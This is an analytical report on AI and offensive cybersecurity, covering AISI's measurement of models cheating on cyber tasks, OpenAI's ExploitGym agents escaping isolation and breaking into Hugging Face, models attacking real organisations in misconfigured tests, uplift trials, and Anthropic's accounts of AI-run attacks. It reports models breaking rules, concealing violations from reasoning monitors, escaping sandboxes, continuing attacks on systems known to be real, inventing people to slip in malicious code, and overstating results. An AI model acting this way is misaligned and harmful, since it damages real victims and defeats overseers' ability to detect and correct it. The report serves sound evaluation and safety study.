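Cheating can inflate a model's score undetectably if only the result is checked, because a flag looks the same however the model got it. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported how often five models from OpenAI and Anthropic had tried to cheat on its cyber tasks. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as an action that is outside the task's scope or against its rules, and that pursues the goal by a route the task should not permit. The definition does not require an intention to deceive. AISI had not prompted any of the models to cheat.

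A language model read the record of each run and flagged rule-breaking. AISI checked this monitor against examples its staff had found by hand, and treats the rates as minimums because the monitor may miss cases. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives AISI's published rates as 14.1% of runs for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475), 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. If the other samples were about as large as GPT-5.4's, chance could explain the differences among the three OpenAI models, but probably not the gap between the highest and lowest rates. More capable models did not cheat more often, and AISI attributes much of the variation to how developers train their models.

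These rates count attempts to cheat, so they don't measure how inaccurate AISI's scores are. Staff read the transcripts behind every published result, and as far as the institute knows, undetected cheating hasn't inflated any of them. Cheating could even lower a score if a model uses up its budget on shortcuts that fail. But according to AISI, cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

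Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable check, because the models did not consistently admit it and described their conduct as wrong less than half the time. Reading their written reasoning also misses many cases. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, and that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the violation in 40% of cases. Evaluators must therefore examine what the models did, which takes time they may not have before a release.

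Some of the cheating was itself hacking, with models attacking machines outside the test and probing the scoring software. In one task that AISI had accidentally made impossible, a model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems. The attempt triggered a security alert and did no damage, but AISI thinks it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

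### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the same month, a similar attempt succeeded on a much larger scale. OpenAI was running ExploitGym with tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work separately and without internet access. On 8 July, agents got around both restrictions and began exchanging messages on an improvised message board. Between 11 and 13 July, hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran commands on 41 of the servers that process its users' data, gained administrator-level control of one group of machines and copied four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report.

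Hugging Face's security team detected the intruders, shut them out and announced the attack on 16 July. OpenAI noticed nothing unusual until 19 July. By then the agents had also taken control of part of OpenAI's own research network. OpenAI connected this activity to the Hugging Face attack the next day and disclosed its role on 21 July.

OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using a similar message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June staff traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run and decided they did not need to stop it. The company had monitors that read its models' reasoning but was not running them on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, though it made this estimate in hindsight.

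#### What the outside investigators could see

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. Over six days at the company, they examined more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

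The investigators estimate that they had a little over 90% of the relevant agents' activity on the board. OpenAI set the dates and could redact confidential information, although the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note. They could not run the main model. Because the transcripts were so long, they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read them, and found that it made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was analysing. About 7% of the transcripts also contained falsified records of commands, all small experiments as far as they could tell. The findings about the agents' reasoning are therefore less certain than the outline of the attack, of which Hugging Face and OpenAI have their own records.

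#### Why the agents did it

OpenAI (2026) first said the agents attacked Hugging Face to get the test's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked. Agents had already calculated the flags for their tasks, but they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected a grader to reject any flag they had not captured through the intended flaw. OpenAI's version did not include that check, so the agents could have scored perfectly by submitting the flags they had, without attacking Hugging Face.

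OpenAI now accepts that the attack did not improve any score, but it still describes looking up solutions online as a primary driver. In both explanations, the agents were trying to pass a test, often one they could not pass honestly. Of the tasks agents discussed on the board, 93% came from the 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The evidence for motive is mostly text the agents wrote, and AISI's findings show that such text can leave out a great deal, but in this case the messages, the reasoning and the choice of targets all fit the same explanation. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway, while a few refused.

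#### Capability without a human attacker

The intrusion shows that AI agents can do some of the same things in the real world as in a simulation. They found unknown flaws in a real company's systems without access to its source code, and got far before a security team stopped them. This partly answers the objection that ranges such as Zero Energy have no defenders. It is weak evidence of what one criminal with one agent could do, because hundreds of agents worked together for days, some with very large budgets and most on an unreleased model. OpenAI had also run the agents without the filters that block dangerous cyber requests in its public products. The investigators thought these filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

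The attack was not misuse by a person, because nobody asked for it. Each agent's instructions were to exploit one specified flaw in one test program, and OpenAI intended nothing else. Because the agents were not helping a human attacker, the case does not measure uplift and should not be counted among crimes committed with AI. There was also no harmful request for a model to refuse. The capability is still relevant to misuse, because a criminal with similar agents could order such an attack.

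### Other tests that reached real systems

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, models broke into the real systems of three organisations. All six took place in an environment belonging to Irregular. According to the prompt, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. OpenAI later reported that its models had also reached the internet through a misconfigured environment at Irregular.

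The Anthropic models used basic techniques, so these cases are weaker evidence of advanced capability than the Hugging Face intrusion. They reveal more about how models react when a target turns out to be real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. It eventually recognised in each run that the system was real, and carried on.
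- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real computers downloaded and ran. It had considered that this might be a real attack, but talked itself back into believing it was in a simulation.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic regards the incidents as mainly a failure of the test setup, because the prompt had misled the models. That fairly describes how the incidents began, but it doesn't excuse the four runs in which Opus 4.7 detected that the prompt was wrong. The incidents occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or fewer than one in 20,000, but a developer that runs tests on this scale should still expect them. Neither of the two victims that Anthropic managed to contact had noticed the intrusion.

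AISI found a higher rate in a test where it deliberately allowed internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cyber challenge in July 2026. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, and Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of these actions. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task seem impossible by legitimate means, but agents also broke the rules in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

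OpenAI has since turned ExploitGym's hardest tasks into a test of whether a model targets forbidden systems when it gets stuck. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56% of trials by OpenAI's first count and 48% by its launch figures, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, but a model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested, and OpenAI cautions that the result does not establish that Astra will be reliable elsewhere.

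## Measuring how much models help human attackers

In the tests described so far, models worked alone. To measure uplift, researchers give AI to some people, withhold it from others, and compare how far each group gets with the same attack.

### How an uplift trial works

Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without AI, because those who choose to use it may already be more skilled or motivated. Random assignment balances these differences more closely in larger groups. The control group, which works without AI, shows what participants would probably have achieved without it. Some researchers also compare the two groups at each skill level to learn who benefits.

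An earlier study at Meta shows why random assignment matters. In *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024) had 62 employees, half of them specialists in offensive security, spend an hour on a hacking challenge without AI, then an hour on a different one with Llama 3 405B, one of Meta's models. Novices completed 22% more phases of the attack with the model and experts 6% fewer, but neither difference was statistically significant. Even a clear improvement would have been hard to interpret, because everyone used the model second, after an hour's practice. Some participants may also have been rushed in the second session, which could have hidden a benefit.

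Researchers can measure whether participants complete the attack, how far they get, or how fast they are. Completion is closest to what an attacker needs, but completion rates don't distinguish someone who stalls at the last step from someone who gives up in the first ten minutes. If a task is so hard that nobody finishes, with or without AI, the measured uplift is zero, even if the AI users got much further. Measuring partial progress avoids this problem.

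Comparisons of speed usually include only the people who finished, which partly undoes the benefit of assigning participants to groups at random. If AI helps some weak participants finish when they would otherwise have failed, they will probably be slow and raise the AI group's average time. The comparison will then understate how much time AI saves.

Keeping the control group away from AI is hard. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, warns that search engines now include AI-generated material and that participants can use commercial chatbots after hours. Participants who know each other may also share what they learned. All of this helps the control group, so the measured uplift is too small.

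In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 specialists who had run or were running uplift studies in fields including biology, cybersecurity and education. The specialists reported problems when developers updated a model during a study and when participants' skill at using AI varied widely. Half of the 16 studies they discussed had about 110 participants or fewer, which is often too few to detect a moderate effect, particularly when researchers divide participants by skill.

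### RAND's trial for AISI

RAND ran its trial with 157 participants from September 2025 to January 2026. The participants who had AI used chatbots based on OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The challenges covered network operations, exploiting an operating system, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. RAND arranged them as three attack chains, each a series of tasks leading to a complete attack, and gave participants eight hours to work on them.

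Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, novices' completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI than without it. For "technical" participants, some of whom had a background in security, it was 5 points higher. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast. Aguirre and colleagues say the differences in chain completion were generally not statistically significant, and neither were the differences in speed.

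AI helped novices most with the first questions in a chain. The researchers call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people enough basic knowledge or motivation to keep going rather than improving their work equally at every step. If this pattern is real, chatbots of that generation could have increased the number of people who attempt an attack by more than the number who complete one. Attempts still matter to defenders because some targets are easier to attack than anything in the trial.

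Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse at least once, and 40% of those, or about a fifth of all the AI users, needed three or more follow-up messages. The refusals slowed people down, so the trial measured the uplift that remains when developers' safeguards are on. This is a fair measure of what an ordinary customer could gain, but not a good guide to how much a criminal could gain with a model that doesn't refuse.

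### How an 18-point difference can be insignificant

An 18-point gain sounds large, but small groups can differ by that much through chance. Suppose that 40 novices had AI and 40 did not. These group sizes are an assumption, roughly what RAND would have had if it had split its participants evenly into two skill tiers. Suppose also that about half of the novices completed the chain. The standard error, which measures how much the difference between the groups would typically vary by chance, is then

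√(0.5 × 0.5/40 + 0.5 × 0.5/40) ≈ 0.112

or about 11 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the usual 95% margin of about 22 points. An observed gain of 18 points is therefore compatible with anything from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 40. The margin would be narrower if completion were much rarer or much more common than 50%.

The result is too uncertain to establish that AI helped, but it is even weaker evidence that AI did not help. If the true uplift were 18 points, a trial of this assumed size would produce a statistically significant result only about 36% of the time. To raise that to 80%, the researchers would need about 120 people in each group, three times as many. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends that researchers state clearly what a small study could and could not have detected, which would discourage readers from interpreting a statistically insignificant result as showing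 no effect.

The apparent advantage of novices over technical participants is even less certain, because it is the difference between two uncertain numbers, 18 and 5. That difference is 13 points, well within its margin of error of about 31 points under the same assumptions. Novices also had the larger gain in speed, but this result came from the same people, so it doesn't independently confirm the advantage.

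*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets a stricter threshold for new causal claims than the usual 95% standard. Chance alone would cross it only once in 200 trials, instead of once in 20. In the example, a gain would have to exceed 31 points to meet it. The guidelines also advise treating a single study as evidence about the particular combination of people, tasks and AI system it tested. This advice applies to RAND's results, because the AI systems changed within months.

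### The same challenges with an agent

In June 2026 RAND published *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), a retest of the same challenges with the AI available that April. The researchers used Claude Code with two newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total usage fees. The researchers gave instructions that contained no meaningful security knowledge and intervened only when a process stopped responding.

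RAND's retest used newer models than the trial, and they worked as agents. A trial participant had to understand a chatbot's suggestion, carry it out and report what happened, and could go wrong at any step. Claude Code does all of this itself. Because RAND changed both the models and how they worked, we can't tell from the retest how much each change contributed.

In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) gave 41 competitors in a university hacking competition a chat assistant and ran autonomous agents on the same 17 new challenges. The assistant and the agents used the same three Claude models. The best agent scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, which would have put it second among the human teams. It ran for about four hours and cost $95 in fees, while the people had 24 hours. Claude Code, the harness that RAND later used, would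 have come third with Sonnet 4.5.

The agents may have done so well because many competitors, judging by their chat logs, did little more than pass commands and output between the model and the computer. They typically returned a command's output 23 seconds after the model suggested it, and they rejected fewer than 1% of its suggestions. Removing such a person saves time and loses little. The model also mattered, since the best agent's score fell from 4,900 to 1,100 when it used the weaker Claude Haiku 3.5. Both changes in RAND's retest therefore probably contributed to the result. The comparison slightly favours the agents because they had up to three attempts at each challenge.

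Unlike the earlier randomised trial, RAND's retest had no participants and no control group. Researchers who had studied the challenges operated Claude Code themselves. A novice might have trouble installing the tool, choosing a target or noticing that a process has frozen. The retest therefore measured what Claude Code could do when these researchers operated it, and the claim that people without security expertise could now do the same is an inference.

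The inference is still strong. Almost nobody in the trial had completed the harder chains, even with a chatbot and eight hours, so success on every challenge is too large a change to be explained by chance. A control group is most useful when the effect is small or the baseline is unknown, and neither was true here. The careless attacker who broke into 14 companies with Claude Code and Codex is also evidence that such tools can supply skills their user appears to lack.

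Sperisen and colleagues saw a model save time and money by building on progress that a different model had left behind on the target. They present this as a risk, because an attacker's agent could exploit a system that its owner had only partly cleaned up after an earlier break-in. It also means that at least one run did not start from scratch, so its measured time and cost may be too low.

Like AISI's ranges, the challenges had no defenders. Sperisen and colleagues point out that tests of attack alone also leave out the help AI gives to defenders. The retest is becoming dated, since Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that OpenAI's newest models have beaten AISI's most difficult range.

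### Novices or experts

Which attacks are likely to increase depends partly on whether AI helps novices or experts more. *Decompiling the Synergy*, a study of reverse engineering by Basque, Doria and colleagues, supports the view that novices gain more. The researchers observed 24 novices and 24 experts trying to work out what two programs did. Each person had AI for one program, chosen at random, and worked without it on the other. The researchers scored written explanations from 0 to 8 and divided the score by the minutes spent.

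With AI, the novices' average rate rose by about 98%, from 0.04 to 0.07 points a minute after rounding, while the experts' rate barely changed. If AI made no difference, a gain this large among novices would occur by chance about 3% of the time, which meets the usual standard for statistical significance but not the stricter one that the guidelines propose. The size of the gain is also uncertain, because the paper elsewhere gives the novices' rate without AI as 0.06, which would imply a much smaller improvement. The novices' rate with AI was no longer measurably different from the experts' rate, but the study had too few people to establish that novices had caught up.

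The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, correctly named functions that implemented standard algorithms 85% of the time, compared with 66% for people. Experts also finished several of these functions faster with AI, but they took longer on some custom-written code, so their overall rate hardly changed. Results were worse for finding vulnerabilities. Three participants reported a nonexistent flaw that a model had suggested, and they spent more than three times as long as average on the functions concerned.

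Results from hacking competitions seem to point the other way. The company Hack The Box, which sells security training, ran a three-day competition called NeuroGrid in November 2025. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* compares 120 teams that used AI agents under human supervision with 958 teams that worked without AI, on the same 36 challenges. Mitchell (2026), in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*, presents the results as a gain for the strong, but that is true only of speed:

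| Teams compared | Solve rate with AI, relative to human-only teams | Extra speed with AI |
|---|---|---|
| All teams | 3.2 times | 43% |
| Top 10% | 2.3 times | 186% |
| Top 5% | 1.69 times | 312% |

AI teams had their largest relative advantage in solving challenges when Hack The Box included weaker teams in the comparison, and their largest advantage in speed when it included only the best teams. The best human team solved all 36 challenges, while the best AI team solved 32. Mitchell adds that low-ranked AI teams were 12.5% slower than comparable human teams, often because they got stuck in unproductive loops. AI could therefore help a weak team solve a challenge it would otherwise have missed, but still waste much of the team's time.

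#### What the measures hide

Part of the disagreement comes from arithmetic. If the best human teams solve 60% of the challenges, an AI team that solves all of them reaches only 1.67 times their rate. Weak teams solve so few that a modest gain produces a large ratio. On NeuroGrid's "Very Easy" challenges, AI teams solved 42.6% and human teams 19.1%. On the "Easy" ones, AI teams solved 20.1% and human teams 5.9%. AI could be said to have helped more on the Easy challenges if measured by ratio (3.4 against 2.2), or more on the Very Easy ones if measured by difference (23.5 percentage points against 14.2).

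If Hack The Box ranked AI and human teams separately, the top 5% consisted of only six AI teams and 48 human teams. Six exceptional teams would be enough to produce the 312% figure, whether or not AI made them exceptional.

#### Differences in the tasks

The reverse-engineering study tested comprehension. Participants could read the programs but not run them, and the AI mostly explained code or suggested names, which is of little use to an expert but helps a novice who doesn't recognise a standard algorithm. NeuroGrid gave teams agents that could act, and three days to use them on many problems. A skilled team can tell which problems to hand over and can stop an agent that is taking the wrong approach, so it makes sense that skilled teams would save the most time.

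The word "novice" also covers people with different levels of experience, so a result for one group may not hold for another. The novices in the reverse-engineering study averaged two years' experience in the field, and the researchers recruited people who had already used AI for it. Some of RAND's novices needed help with the first questions of an attack.

#### Who chose to use AI

Basque and colleagues randomly assigned when each person had AI, but NeuroGrid's teams chose whether to use it. A team able to set up an agent for a competition is probably more capable or more committed than the average entrant. Consistent with this, more than half of the human teams that attempted a challenge solved none, compared with just over a quarter of the AI teams. Some of those human teams may have looked at one problem and left.

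Among teams that solved at least one challenge, the solve rate was 27% with AI and 16% without, a ratio of 1.7 rather than 3.2. Hack The Box calculated the two ratios differently, so they aren't exactly comparable. Still, some of the apparent benefit to weaker teams may come from human-only entrants who hardly tried.

Selection is easier to see in the company's 2026 competition, where AI was optional. Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* reports that 17 of the top 25 teams had registered an AI agent, compared with only 16 of the next 75. Hack The Box says this association does not prove that the agents caused the better results. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* says the people who brought agents were those who "least needed help". The figures are good evidence that skilled people adopt AI early, and skilled attackers probably do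 too, but they don't measure how much the AI helped the skilled teams.

A competition's rules can also affect how teams choose to use AI. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) analysed an international student competition in which teams could steer a model themselves, build an autonomous agent or combine the two. Teams that built agents or combined the two approaches completed more of the challenges that required repeated testing and tool use. But the organisers offered up to 25% bonus credit for autonomous or customised systems, even to teams that solved nothing, which may have attracted ambitious teams to those systems.

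#### Skill with AI

Experience using AI on security problems may matter as well as security expertise. In the competition that Tang and colleagues studied, 64% of people who knew little about security but had used AI on many security problems earned middling or high scores. Of those with neither kind of experience, 85% solved one challenge or none. Only 22 of the 41 participants reported low security expertise, so both percentages describe small groups. Everyone had access to AI, so the study can't show how much AI helped them. But the results suggest that a trial that sorts people only by security knowledge, as RAND's did with its novices and technical participants, could miss a large difference between people in the same group.

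Tang and colleagues also found that 91% of the errors they attributed to models' safety restrictions were in the logs of people with little experience of using AI for security. They blamed much of this on badly worded requests, since the autonomous agents used the same models without this problem. If attackers behave similarly, the refusals that slowed half of RAND's AI users would mostly hinder beginners, and less so as they learned to use the tools.

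## Judging reports of AI-assisted attacks

RAND could choose its participants, decide who got AI and watch them work, but nobody can do that with real attackers. The public learns about them from accounts that AI developers, security companies, governments and journalists decided to publish, and some of these sources saw much more of the attacks they describe than others did.

### Five questions to ask

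Five questions usually bring out how much an account establishes:

- Who saw what? A developer sees the attacker's requests and the model's replies. An incident responder sees the victim's machines. A journalist may have seen only a press release.
- What did the AI do? It may have translated an email, or it may have run commands inside the victim's network.
- What did the human do? Picking the target, supplying a stolen password and approving the next step are all part of the attack.
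- Did the attack succeed? The number of organisations "targeted" can include some that the attacker only scanned.
- Who else confirms it? A second account adds something only if its author had separate evidence.

Reports of an attack can seem independent when they all rely on one source. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed a spying campaign that had used Claude. The OECD's *Chinese State-Sponsored Hackers Use Anthropic's Claude AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents run by an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, classifies the campaign as having caused real harm. But that classification relies on news articles, and the entry repeats Anthropic's own estimate of how much of the work AI did. The newspaper coverage and the OECD entry therefore don't independently confirm Anthropic's report.

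### From assistants to agents

In the early cases, there was little doubt that humans did the work. *AI Hacking Incidents*, a public list of reported attacks, has entries for five groups of state hackers who used ChatGPT, all dated February 2024. It classes each as AI assisting a human. None of the list's 27 entries for 2024 is an attack carried out by AI.

By August 2025, at least one criminal had handed much more of the work to AI. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes someone who used Claude Code to steal organisations' data and then threatened to publish it. The criminal supplied standing instructions and preferred methods. Claude looked for ways in, helped during live break-ins and sorted the stolen files. It also studied the victims' finances to suggest ransom amounts and wrote the demands, which ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000.

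Anthropic wrote that an AI-assisted extortion operation had "potentially" affected at least 17 organisations in a month. It did not say how many received a demand or whether anyone paid, so the report does not establish that all 17 were extorted. The ransom note and other exhibits in the report are simulations, not the original evidence. Anthropic later added that the attacker had started from remote-access connections that were already compromised, so the human may have contributed more to getting in than the first account suggests.

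#### The campaign against about 30 targets

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) followed in November. It attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. (GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group", the company's label for attackers who misuse AI.) The group targeted roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that "a handful" of the intrusions succeeded.

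The operators chose the targets and decided when to move from reconnaissance to exploitation, whether to use stolen login details, and which data to take. Anthropic estimates from the number, speed and pattern of requests that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. At peak times Claude carried out several operations a second, too many for a person to direct one by one.

Anthropic's estimate of 80% to 90% is good evidence that Claude did most of the hands-on work, but it is unclear what the percentage measures. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a human for two to ten minutes; in another, Claude worked for two to six hours and a human for five to twenty minutes. If Claude's shortest times coincided with the human's shortest, and its longest with the human's longest, people supplied about 3% to 5% of the working time, not the 10% to 20% that the estimate implies. Preparation,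 such as building the software that coordinated the agents, could account for the difference. Either way, the estimate can't be reliably compared with a percentage from another company's report.

Claude also frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported login details that didn't work and presented public information as a critical discovery. The operators had to check its claims, and Anthropic may not have seen these checks. For the same reason, investigators can't treat a log in which Claude reports a successful break-in as proof that one happened.

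#### The missing indicators

Publishing indicators of compromise is a common way to let others check such a report. These are traces, such as internet addresses or the fingerprints of malicious files, that defenders can search for in their own records. The November report included none. It also named no victims and did not explain how Anthropic knew that the group was Chinese or worked for a state. The objection is serious because outside researchers could not test the account, and companies could not use it to find out whether they had been targets.

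The lack of published indicators could have innocent explanations. Publishing them also tells an attacker what to change, and the group relied overwhelmingly on standard open-source tools, so it may have left few distinctive traces. Anthropic says it shared information with the authorities, industry partners and affected organisations, but other readers can't use privately shared information to judge the report's claims.

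The objection weakens some of Anthropic's claims more than others. Its claim that Claude carried out the attacks is credible without outside evidence, because the company had direct records of what its model did and little to gain from inventing a case in which its own product spied on governments. The claim of state sponsorship is less secure. Usage records don't show who employs a user, and Anthropic published no other grounds for the claim.

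Later publications supplied some of the missing details. A June 2026 study by Anthropic staff added that GTG-1002 had compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries, but it still gave no indicators. Anthropic's September 2026 report includes indicators for some of its cases.

### Anthropic's cases from September 2026

The September report covers activity that Anthropic stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of its cyber cases, Anthropic says, AI carried out or coordinated the operation, while people set the targets and reviewed what the agents took. Three of the cases are especially large:

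| | GTG-20006 | GTG-50014 | GTG-10007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected operators | Russian state espionage group | Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a data-theft and extortion collective | Chinese-speaking group, probably based in Changsha |
| Scale | More than 20 organisations targeted | Several sets of attackers; no total given | About 50 organisations targeted |
| What people did | Directed the operation and refined its automated workflows | Set general goals | Built the workflows, used their output and took part in some intrusions |
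| What Claude did | Much of the work at every stage | Explored networks, wrote and ran scripts, extracted data | Reconnaissance, searching for flaws, writing exploits, work inside networks |
| Outcome | Email stolen from at least eight organisations, among other thefts | More than a terabyte stolen from one company, among other thefts | At least three organisations breached |

#### GTG-20006

This group focused on Ukraine and European governments, and was particularly interested in military drones. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole the complete development software for a drone's vision system. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. Claude helped build the group's tools, ran parts of the intrusions under the operators' direction and organised hundreds of gigabytes of stolen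 data. When a security product detected one of the tools, AI agents reworked the tool.

Anthropic considers its attribution consistent with public reporting that links the activity to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage group. Microsoft described one of the group's methods of theft in July 2026, which makes it more likely that the attacks took place as Anthropic describes. But Anthropic cites Microsoft's report only for the method and the malware, so the account of what AI contributed still depends on Anthropic's own records.

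The case is strong evidence of AI use and successful theft, but weaker evidence of uplift, because a group of this kind could presumably already spy on governments without Claude. The most plausible gain is speed. Anthropic suggests that capable attackers can now replace a detected tool faster than defenders can respond, but it qualifies this with "at least in theory" and gives no measurements.

#### GTG-50014

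ShinyHunters was already known for stealing large amounts of data and demanding payment to keep it private. Anthropic found several groups of suspected affiliates, who seemed to use separate tools. They stole hundreds of thousands of national identifiers and millions of payment card records from one technology provider. At an airline, they reached systems holding the records of tens of millions of passengers. They also claimed they could control electric car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers, but criminals who want a ransom have a reason to exaggerate.

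One affiliate broke into a software provider and stole the data of about 200 of its customers. The affiliate then collected login tokens from more than 40 companies in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all of this work. In another case, the attackers went from one stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

These times would be more informative if Anthropic had compared them with the same group's earlier attacks. Anthropic says AI increased the scale and severity of an existing criminal business, which is plausible, but it gives no measurement of the increase. Some of the attackers ran Claude on access keys stolen from their victims, so they may not have paid for the help.

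#### GTG-10007

Two members of this group were undergraduates studying computing in Hunan. One member had been an intern at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. The group ran teams of agents on several projects in parallel, and some of the projects continued while the members were away. The group took student data from an education company, gained access to a retailer's live systems and obtained citizens' names, phone numbers and addresses from a government agency in South-East Asia.

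Agents also searched security products for unknown flaws. According to Anthropic, the group found several in one major product and confirmed them in its own laboratory. A separate workflow produced more than a dozen "possible" zero-days in a month. Because Claude has a record of overstating its results, these should not be added to the count of confirmed flaws.

Some details of the case are hard to reconcile. Anthropic describes a sustained espionage operation that collected public material matching state intelligence priorities, yet the group aimed its hands-on work only at victims in China. If so, either the automated workflows reached the agency in South-East Asia largely on their own, or "hands-on" has a narrow meaning. Chinese companies would also be odd targets for Chinese state hackers. Anthropic names no sponsor, and the evidence fits equally well with ambitious students building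 a portfolio or working for a contractor.

#### How far the cases support Anthropic's conclusion

Anthropic concludes from its cases that "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". The three large cases are a poor basis for this, because one group appears to belong to an experienced intelligence service, another appears to belong to a criminal collective with a record of major thefts, and the third included people with security training. The lone activist in another of Anthropic's cases, GTG-50029, and the careless attacker who broke into 14 companies fit the conclusion better. Anthropic's view that such campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier is an informed judgement, but there is no comparison group to support it.

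The cases also differ in how easily others can check them. For GTG-20006, Anthropic names the malware. For GTG-50014, it lists internet addresses and the places where the attackers sent stolen data. The section on GTG-10007, the case with the most puzzling attribution, has no such list, so outsiders have the least information for checking it.

### The 832 banned accounts

Anthropic chose its case studies because they were notable. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) looked at a wider group of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised what each account had done and matched it to MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue, which produced 13,873 observations.

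Most of the misuse was preparation. In 69% of the accounts, users sought help developing attack capabilities, mainly malware. Users moved between machines inside a network with Claude's help in only 54 accounts (6.5%). Most users still worked with an agent, as 80% had misused Claude Code.

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score adds together how threatening the user appeared, how much the model contributed, and how much damage the user caused or could have caused. It measures how concerning a case is, not how likely an attack is to succeed. The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from about 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second.

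If the accounts were spread fairly evenly over the year, the rise is too large to be explained by chance, but it might be explained by how Anthropic selected the accounts. The study includes only accounts with enough detail to identify the methods used, so if investigators kept fuller records in the second half, those records would have shown more harm and scores would have gone up. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

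Other results suggest a smaller change in behaviour. The median account used Claude for 16 techniques in both halves, and the most common techniques stayed much the same. Activity shifted modestly from building tools towards finding accounts and extracting data on a victim's network. Sorting scores into bands can exaggerate a modest shift, because a small general increase will push many accounts over a boundary if they started just below it. Average scores for the two halves would be more informative than the share of accounts above a boundary.

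The study is also weak evidence for its claim that the number of attackers using AI is growing, because it covers only a selected subset of banned accounts, and one attacker may have several accounts. It also links high risk to movement inside a network, but part of that link comes from how the risk score is calculated. The 54 accounts that used Claude for this movement had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. The score counts both how much the model helped and how much damage the attacker can do, and an attacker who is already inside a network has usually had more help and can do more damage.

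The study is most useful as a description of what people asked Claude to do before Anthropic caught them. It also suggests that a list of the techniques an account used is a poor guide to how dangerous the account was. GTG-1002 used 30 techniques and received the maximum risk score of 100, while several low-risk accounts used more. GTG-1002 stood out because it had built a system in which Claude moved from one stage of an attack to the next without waiting for instructions.

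### Google's findings on agent-run attacks

The *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a regular report from Google's Threat Intelligence Group, draws on the use of Google's Gemini models and on the work of Mandiant, Google's incident response business. Mandiant examines victims' systems, so it can find AI-assisted attacks that used another company's model.

In September 2026 Google described an attack in which AI agents collected thousands of login details in less than six hours. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), an attacker broke into an organisation's cloud systems and then built the agents from an AI coding chatbot and written instructions. The agents fixed their own technical problems and changed internet addresses without an operator.

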